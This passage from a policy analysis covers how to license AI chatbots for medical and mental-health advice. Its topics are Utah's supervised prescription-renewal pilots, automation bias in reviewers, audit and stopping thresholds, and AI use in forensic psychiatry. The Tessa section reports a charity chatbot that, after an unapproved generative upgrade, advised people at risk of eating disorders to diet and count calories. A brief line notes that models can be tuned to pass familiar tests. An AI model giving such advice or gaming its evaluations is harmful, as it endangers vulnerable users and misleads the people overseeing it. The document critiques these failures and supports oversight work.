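| Physician reviews afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Physician reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% each month | Monthly |

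Legion's AI has to hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. Its decisions must match physicians' more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests in the first stage and nine in 1,000 in the second.

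Doctronic's early results would have failed that test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. Its own physicians did the early reviews, so the state has started an independent one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) notes that a clinician was still authorising every request in November. A slow start is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how the later stages, with looser supervision, work.

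An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether the AI wrongly refused a hay fever tablet or wrongly renewed a blood thinner. Utah therefore also has disagreements graded by risk. Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far have ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That addresses the board's concern about the first stage but not the third. The board could only advise the state. Before the first patient joins, a licence should specify who can stop the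 service.

Utah may soon define review more strictly. In a draft law of 24 November 2026, "meaningful review" means that a licensed professional judges the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not count:

- checking only a sample
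- checking after the patient has received the output
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information

By this definition, Nolla's second and third stages involve no meaningful review, and systems at those stages could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. A service that gave personal advice through Claude could not reach those stages, because Anthropic's policy requires review in advance.

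### When the harm is an overdose or an offence

Acne is a sensible place to start because a patient who reacts badly to a cream sees the rash, stops using the cream and complains. Nolla also knows who its patients are, and a physician who spots a mistake the next day can usually still correct it.

None of this holds for the man whose sister has asked him to babysit on Saturday. If the chatbot gives him bad advice on Friday night, a review on Monday is too late. Reviews have to happen before bad advice can do harm, which may take only minutes when the advice is about drugs or access to a child. Staged supervision can still work for general information or for reminders of a plan that a therapist wrote. For personal advice where a mistake could kill someone or lead to abuse, a service should stay in the first stage until it has the trial evidence described earlier, and probably for some time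 afterwards.

Complaints are also a poor source of information about these harms. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". A woman who dies of an overdose cannot complain, and her family may not know that she used the service. A child abused by a user will not know that a chatbot was involved. A relapse is easier to discover, but people often hide one from a service they like. When a regular user of the syringe service's chatbot stops replying, staff should treat this as a possible incident and try to reach her.

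An anonymous service cannot do that. Doctronic's patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottles, while the charity may know only what its users type. The charity could give each user a random code for resuming the conversation, then ask returning users what has happened since. It could also invite some users to give contact details for a separate study, and compare how many people leave straight after a particular kind of reply. With all these methods, the charity would lose track of people who never return, who may be doing well or very badly. Because it cannot correct bad advice once a user has gone, it should not move to reviewing personal advice after it is given, even if early results look good.

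### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had to withdraw a chatbot that had shown a small benefit in a randomised trial. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford had designed the chatbot, Tessa, to deliver prewritten lessons about body image, and tested it on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) that worries about weight and shape fell slightly more among women offered Tessa than among those on a waiting list (*d* of about 0.2 at three and six months).

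Cass, the company that ran the software, upgraded its system in 2022 and added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. In an NPR report, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health*, Wells (2023) describes the dispute that followed. Cass said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, but NEDA said that nobody had told it and that it would never have approved the change.

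In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its replies. The replies included advice to lose weight, count calories and weigh herself regularly, which is ordinary for dieters but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A psychologist, Alexis Conason, got similar replies. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May. More than 2,500 people had used it by then, and NEDA said it had not seen such replies before.

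The trial had tested a scripted version of Tessa, which could not have given this advice, and found a modest but real effect. Once Cass added generated answers, NEDA was offering an untested chatbot under the same name. The trial had also recruited women at risk, whereas anyone could use Tessa on the charity's website, including people who were already ill.

A licence should cover only the version that was tested, including the model, its instructions, its filters and the reference material it searches. If any of these changes, the licence should be suspended until somebody repeats the tests. Utah's draft law has a weaker rule that would require hospitals to keep a written record of which version of each AI tool they run.

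### Reviewers who trust the software

Human review protects patients only if reviewers notice mistakes, and people who work with reliable software notice fewer of them. Researchers call this *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

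Explaining a model's advice to clinicians does not reliably protect them from its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Showing them which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss.

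Rare errors are harder still to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. All three experiments used images or written cases, so the figures may not apply to a counsellor who reads chat replies. But her task is similar, and if Therabot's rate of roughly one correction in 2,100 replies is typical, the errors she has to find are much rarer than the tools were.

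This makes Utah's agreement rates harder to interpret. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may agree with it because it is there.

One remedy is to have the counsellor read the man's message before she sees the draft and note in a sentence how she would answer. She could do this for, say, one message in ten, since doing it for every message would take as long as writing the replies. Reading first may also protect clinicians in court. In a *Nature Health* study that Nonalgorithmic describes, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had read a scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand.

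The authority could also add drafts with planted errors to the reviewers' queue, using software to block them from reaching patients. This keeps reviewers alert and measures how much they miss. If a counsellor catches 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and also finds eight real ones, there were probably about ten real errors (8 ÷ 0.8). The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so clinicians should base them on past incidents.

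### What the licence should require

**Retesting.** The service should repeat its safety tests whenever the tested version changes. Detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 3% of disclosures takes about 765 test conversations with each version, by the formula for trial sizes given earlier. Software can run these in a day, though people must grade at least some of them. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already asks applicants for their test cases and runs its own tests to try to break the product before it signs, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. An authority could rerun the same cases after each update. It should add some that the company has never seen, since a company can tune a model to pass a familiar test. An urgent security repair could go live at once and be tested within days. A developer that hosts the model would have to keep the old version running until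 the clinic had finished testing the new one.

Random checks find rare errors slowly. Suppose a service holds 1,000 conversations a week, five of them contain a serious error, and staff read a random 5%. They have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five. On average, they would take a month to find an error, and by then more than 20 would have occurred. If they also overlook half of the errors they read, finding one takes about two months, during which about 40 occur. Staff should therefore read every conversation that mentions an overdose or a child the user has access to, and every one that ends abruptly after a disclosure. They still need a random sample of the rest, because it is the only way to find dangers that nobody thought to look for.

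A licence could set a time limit for connecting users to a person when they ask for one, for example five minutes at level 3. The authority can test this with unannounced calls at night. Keeping one counsellor on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, which many charities cannot afford. The chatbot's permission level could instead depend on whether a counsellor is available, with only general information and emergency numbers offered when nobody is. That would be frustrating at 10 pm, when reThink's users were most active, but it would be worse to promise human help at night and fail to provide it.

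**Thresholds that stop the service.** The authority should fix these in advance, because a clinic under pressure will find reasons to carry on.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model breaks a fixed prohibition or helps somebody get near a child | Stop the chatbot at once |
| The model misses a clear emergency | Suspend personal advice and review the case within a day |
| Staff find ten or more serious errors in a month when four are normal | Admit no new users until someone finds the cause |
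| A user dies or commits an offence | Review the case within three days, and stop if the chatbot contributed |

The last row does not trigger an automatic stop, because some deaths and offences will occur among such patients even if the chatbot helps. The threshold of ten in the third row is a compromise. If the true average is four errors a month, chance alone produces ten or more in fewer than one month in 100. But if the error rate doubles, the count reaches ten in only 28% of months. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but would also stop more good services unnecessarily.

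Thresholds also give staff a reason not to report. If a clinic must close after ten errors, its manager may not want staff to report the tenth. Staff, patients and outsiders should therefore all be able to report directly to the authority. NEDA, for example, learned from an outsider what Tessa was saying. The penalty for hiding an incident should also be heavier than the penalty for having one.

The public saw Doctronic's figures only after the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them from the state. A licensed service should publish its own every three months: the version in use, the number of conversations, corrections, complaints and stoppages, and how many planted errors its reviewers caught. Small services would need to pool or round their numbers, because in a country town a report of one relapse could identify the patient. Some newspapers will print the worst figure without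 the rest, but secret figures look worse if they leak, and publishing lets other clinics learn from incidents.

Without a handover plan, withdrawing a service can leave its users with no help. NEDA withdrew Tessa two days before its human helpline was due to close, so people were about to lose both. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets either side end the pilot at any time, for any reason. A patient who needs blood-pressure tablets can see another doctor, but a man who has told one service about his attraction to children may not find another, or may not be willing to start again.

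The licence criteria already require an agreement with a second service that would take the patients if the chatbot stopped. Before launch, the clinic should set aside enough money for three months of cover by human staff. When the chatbot stops, users should see a truthful notice and a way to reach a person, not an error message. Staff should phone patients whose names they know within a day, beginning with those who live with children or have recently overdosed. Patients should already have a copy of their safety plan that they can use without the software. An anonymous user could take their code to the second service, which would open their earlier conversations only if they agreed. The clinic should rehearse this once a year by switching the chatbot off for an evening, with extra staff on duty, and counting how many users reach a human.

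## Forensic psychiatry and patients who are not free to refuse

Most of the safeguards so far rely on a patient being able to leave a service he distrusts. The man in the secure hospital, who keeps picturing an attack on another patient, cannot leave, and the staff who treat him also help decide when he can.

### Treating a patient and reporting on him

Forensic psychiatrists work for courts and hospitals as well as for patients. In Finland they examine about 80 to 100 people accused of crimes each year. *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* (Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team usually observes the defendant in hospital for about two months. The team then advises the court on whether the defendant was responsible for his actions and whether he needs treatment against his will. The team's report has a section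 on what nurses saw on the ward, so the defendant's everyday behaviour there can become evidence.

The same conflict continues for years after a court sends somebody to hospital. A psychologist helping a patient to control his anger wants him to describe his worst thoughts. If she also advises on leave or discharge, she has to tell other people what she concludes from those thoughts about the danger he poses.

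American ethics guidance requires forensic psychiatrists to tell the people they examine what the examination is for and where confidentiality ends. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, points out that using an outside company's AI may change who receives the information and create records that lawyers can later demand. A warning at the start works better for a two-hour interview than for a year of nightly conversations between a patient and a chatbot.

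### When refusing has a cost

Suppose the hospital offers the man such a chatbot. Even if everyone involved acts in good faith, he has no safe choice. If he uses it honestly, his description of the attack may delay his release. If he uses it but hides the fantasy, he gets little treatment and creates a falsely reassuring record. If he declines, a nurse may note that he "did not engage", and whoever reviews his detention may take this as a sign that he is not trying to change.

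*Virtual reality-assisted psychological treatment of aggression for violent offenders* reports a Swedish study in a maximum-security hospital, where the researchers worried about this pressure. They promised patients that they could leave without giving a reason and that leaving would not affect their treatment or legal status. Of the 14 patients who agreed to take part, seven dropped out, three of them before treatment began. This is a poor result for a treatment, but it suggests that patients believed the promise. It would be more worrying if no patient in a hospital ever refused a chatbot, because they may not feel free to.

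### Practising self-control

A forensic patient could practise staying calm while a language model plays another patient who jumps the queue for the telephone. The closest method tested in controlled trials is virtual-reality aggression training, where a therapist controls the other characters and speaks for them through a voice changer.

Klein Tuente, Bogaerts and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Reality Aggression Prevention Therapy (VRAPT) versus Waiting List Control*, randomly assigned 128 patients in four Dutch forensic hospitals to VRAPT or a waiting list. Over 16 one-hour sessions, patients practised recognising emotions and aggression in other people, then calming an angry virtual character and their own bodies, and finally did role-plays based on what provoked them.

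The training did not reduce aggression. Staff scored each patient's worst behaviour every week, and the training group averaged 6.9 before treatment, 6.9 afterwards and 6.9 three months later. Patients' own reports of aggression improved about equally in both groups. Hostility, anger control and one measure of impulsiveness improved more with training, but these gains had disappeared after three months. Some may have been due to chance, because the researchers tested many measures without correcting for this.

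*The use of virtual reality in forensic‐correctional psychiatric settings* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists reducing aggression among the effective uses of virtual reality. The studies in its table give little support for this. Besides the Dutch trial, the table includes one randomised trial of aggression training, in which 31 outpatients played either a training game with disagreeable characters or a control game with pleasant ones, and the training game worked no better than the control. Aggression scores did fall among 14 Swedish prisoners who took a revised version of the Dutch course, but that study had no control group.

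Patients on the Dutch course had no homework, and they practised in virtual bars and supermarkets that had little to do with life on a locked ward. AI might fix this weakness, since a model could simulate an argument about the ward telephone every night. But the Dutch therapists could stop a scene at once, and they had trained for 16 hours in how to raise and lower the provocation. The treatment supervisors also kept the most aggressive patients out of the trial. A hospital should therefore begin with a therapist in the room and not let a model provoke a violent patient who is alone at night.

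Practice also produces evidence about how dangerous a patient is, even when nobody wants it. The same review describes a German experiment with six men in a forensic hospital who had abused children. When they met a virtual child in risky situations, they usually behaved differently from how they had said they should. A therapist can use that finding, but it would look very bad for the patient in a release report. Anger practice has a similar problem, because a useful session may produce a transcript full of shouting. The Dutch patients said they were angry with the character, not the therapist, but someone who read only the transcript might miss that.

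### Do results from volunteers carry over?

Most of the prevention research described earlier involved volunteers. *Mandated or Voluntary Treatment of Men Who Committed Child Sexual Abuse* (von Franqué and Briken, 2021) compared 22 men whom the authorities had ordered into treatment with 22 who came by choice. All had sexually abused a child, and all were outpatients at the same Hamburg clinic.

Therapists rated each man once a year on a scale from 20 to 80, where a score above 50 may indicate successful treatment. The mandated men and the volunteers both started at about 40, and the average gain was 2.4 points a year. At that rate it would take about four years to pass 50. Mandated men scored about two points lower overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the volunteers scored higher on the half of the scale that covers engagement, such as believing they could change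 and understanding their own risks.

This is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that compulsion makes no difference. The therapists rated their own patients, and nobody measured reoffending or followed an untreated group. The statistical model fitted one rate of improvement to everyone, so it could not be used to test whether volunteers improved faster. The clinic excluded people with psychotic symptoms, so the man in the secure hospital could not have joined either group.

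The mandated men were also less likely to let the clinic use their data for research. Of the 111 it admitted, 40% did not agree, compared with 22% of the 85 volunteers. Studies of mandated patients may therefore miss more of the people who distrust the clinic, who are the most likely to hide things from a chatbot.

The exercises may well work for both volunteers and detained patients. Evidence about users' honesty carries over least from one group to the other, because a volunteer who tells an anonymous service about a fantasy usually risks less than a detained patient who tells his hospital. A service with a good record among volunteers should run a new pilot before it opens on a secure ward.

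### Drafting and summarising records

A patient's file may run to thousands of pages, and a model that puts it in order could save days of work. There is little direct evidence on how well models do this with forensic files. Petroni, Alaimo and colleagues (2025), in *A case study of forensic psychiatry experts' reports analysis*, found that GPT-4o could extract information from forensic reports and summarise it, but they tested it on only two reports. The error rates that Hudon collected come mostly from general medicine:

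| Model and task | Invented material | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, clinical summaries | In 42% of summaries | In 47% of summaries |
| GPT-4 Turbo, discharge narratives | 0.23 per narrative (physicians: 0.31) | 1.75 per narrative (physicians: 0.86) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clinical summaries | In 2 of 100 | In 25 of 100 |

None of these models is current, and invented details seem to be getting rarer. Omissions have been harder to reduce, and they are harder to spot because the summary still reads smoothly. A court could reach a different decision if the summary left out that a patient had stopped taking his medicine, or that a witness had contradicted the main account.

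Hudon recommends using AI "around the report" rather than to write it. A model could build a chronology with each entry linked to the original page, but the psychiatrist would do all the reasoning about credibility and danger. Before using the model on a live case, the hospital would test it on old or invented files and count what it left out. These are sensible licence conditions, although they rest more on general principles than on forensic trials.

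### Rating the risk of violence

In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) gave ten invented cases to three criminologists and to the September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The criminologists used the HCR-20, a standard guide to 20 risk factors for violence. The models did not receive the manual, only general instructions based on the same approach.

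| | Criminologists | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, from 1 (low) to 5 (high) | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Agreement within the group (1 is perfect) | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The models gave more weight than the criminologists to past violence and less to recent improvement. In one case, a criminologist noted a man's six months of better impulse control, while Claude concluded from his history that the danger remained high. The models also recommended intensive treatment more often and gradual return to the community less often. A patient cannot change his history, so a hospital that followed the models' recommendations might keep patients longer however much they improved.

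The cases were fictional, so nobody can say which ratings were right. The models' closer agreement could mean that they made the same mistake. The published figures also need checking, because they put 15% of the criminologists' 30 ratings in the lowest category, which would be 4.5 ratings.

Lieslehto and colleagues trained a text classifier on real reports from 253 Finnish examinations to find out which passages went with a finding that the defendant was not criminally responsible. Using only the section on the psychiatric assessment, the classifier scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reproduced the experts' verdicts rather than predicting violence, and the team did not intend it for clinical use. Neither study reports how often a language model wrongly labels a real patient as dangerous.

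Even a good error rate would not settle whether to use such a tool. Abreu Filho (2026), in *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis*, proposes judging these systems by *net benefit*, which counts the harm of wrongly detaining people as well as the violence prevented. The usual formula is:

net benefit = (true alarms / *N*) − (false alarms / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of patients and *t* is the lowest risk of violence at which the decision-maker would keep somebody detained. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would commit serious violence within a year of release. A model flags 40 of them, and also flags 190 harmless patients. If *t* is 10%, society accepts nine needless detentions to prevent one violent offence, and the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.190 × 1/9, or about +0.019. If *t* is 25%, it accepts only three, and the net benefit is about −0.023. Releasing everyone has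 a net benefit of zero, so using the model is better than releasing everyone when *t* is 10% but worse when *t* is 25%. A legislature or court should set *t* openly, because otherwise a developer will set it by deciding how cautious to make the model.

A model's rating may add to the biases that human assessors already have. In a survey across 39 countries that Lieslehto's team cites, 79% of forensic mental health professionals were concerned about bias in these evaluations. Palo Alto University's *Roles, Risks, & Regulation of AI in Forensic Psychiatry* warns that judges and clinicians are relying too heavily on AI output, and that models could strengthen the association people make between mental illness and crime.

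### What the rules forbid

Anthropic bans customers from using its models to make or suggest criminal-justice decisions, including decisions to detain somebody or to grant or revoke early or conditional release. Because the ban covers suggestions, a system that advised a court on a patient's release would breach it even if a human made the final decision. The company also bans tools that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a system that warned nurses of a patient's rising anger might be acceptable.

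The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI that relies *solely* on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A tool that scored a patient's risk of offending from his chats and a personality test would probably break this rule, but one that also considered the assault he was hospitalised for committing might not. Since nearly every forensic patient has a documented offence, the prohibition may protect few of them.

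### A summary of therapy chats in a release report

Suppose the man has talked to the chatbot on 60 evenings. His psychiatrist asks Claude for a two-page summary, and Claude provides one without making any recommendation. She reads it and writes her own report advising the court against leave.

Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summarising from its human-review requirement for high-risk advice, but the criminal-justice ban is a separate rule with no such exemption. The ban permits analysis that people have agreed to, unless somebody uses it for a prohibited purpose, so the man's consent would not be enough on its own. A paragraph headed "continuing signs of danger" is probably a suggestion, while a dated list of everything he said about the other patient probably is not. Most summaries would fall between the two, because choosing what to include already influences the reader.

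The answer may also depend on the country. The ban seems to apply where a criminal court controls release. Where an administrative tribunal decides on release, the case might instead come under Anthropic's rule for civil and administrative matters, which allows AI recommendations if a qualified person reviews them and the patient knows AI is being used. A hospital should get Anthropic's interpretation in writing.

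Even a permitted summary could be unfair. If the hospital made one every month, and each had the 25% chance of an omission found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the year's 12 summaries left something out (assuming the errors are independent). The omission might be his statement that he had told a nurse about the urge and moved to another table.

### Keep therapy separate, or link it with safeguards?

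Some people would keep therapeutic AI completely separate from risk assessment. Their best argument is that therapy depends on candour, and a patient who expects the court to read his chats has a strong reason to say what he thinks it wants to hear. The court would lose little without them, because nobody has shown that such chats predict violence.

Others would allow linked use if the patient knows about it beforehand, has legal advice and can get an independent review. They would argue that clinicians already use what they learn in therapy, and that a transcript is more exact than a nurse's memory. A patient who has made real progress may want the court to see it. And if a patient spends months planning an attack in writing, keeping the conversation confidential could put the next victim in danger.

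If each patient could decide whether to release his chats, those with reassuring transcripts would release them, and courts would soon assume that everyone else had something to hide. Separation would therefore have to bind the patient as well as the hospital, which is hard on a patient whose chats would help him.

| Condition in the licence | Separate | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the chats | A therapist who takes no part in release decisions | The treatment team and, if the chats enter a report, the patient's lawyer |
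| What the patient hears first | Nothing he writes will enter a report, except an imminent threat | Exactly who may use the chats and for what, with a reminder at each session |
| Legal advice | Available if staff invoke the exception | Free, before he first uses the chatbot |
| If he refuses or stops | Reports do not mention it | The same, and he gets equivalent human therapy |
| Use in a release report | None, even at his request | Quoted passages with the model's prompts, never a summary alone |
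| Review | Regular checks that nobody has opened the chats improperly | An outside clinician reads the full transcript, and the patient can reply |
| AI risk ratings | None | None |

Separation is the better starting point for therapy and role-play. The benefits of AI role-play in secure hospitals are unproven, so it makes little sense to ask patients to risk their liberty for it. The exception for imminent threats would still let staff prevent an attack, provided they treat a fantasy as a reason to talk to a patient and not as a threat in itself. Patients could show their progress through their behaviour on the ward, as they do now.

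Separation is difficult in small hospitals, where the only therapist may be a psychologist who also writes the reports. Such a hospital could pay a therapist from elsewhere to supervise the chatbot remotely. If it cannot, it should not offer AI therapy to detained patients, though it could still use a model to put court papers and old medical records in date order for the psychologist to check.
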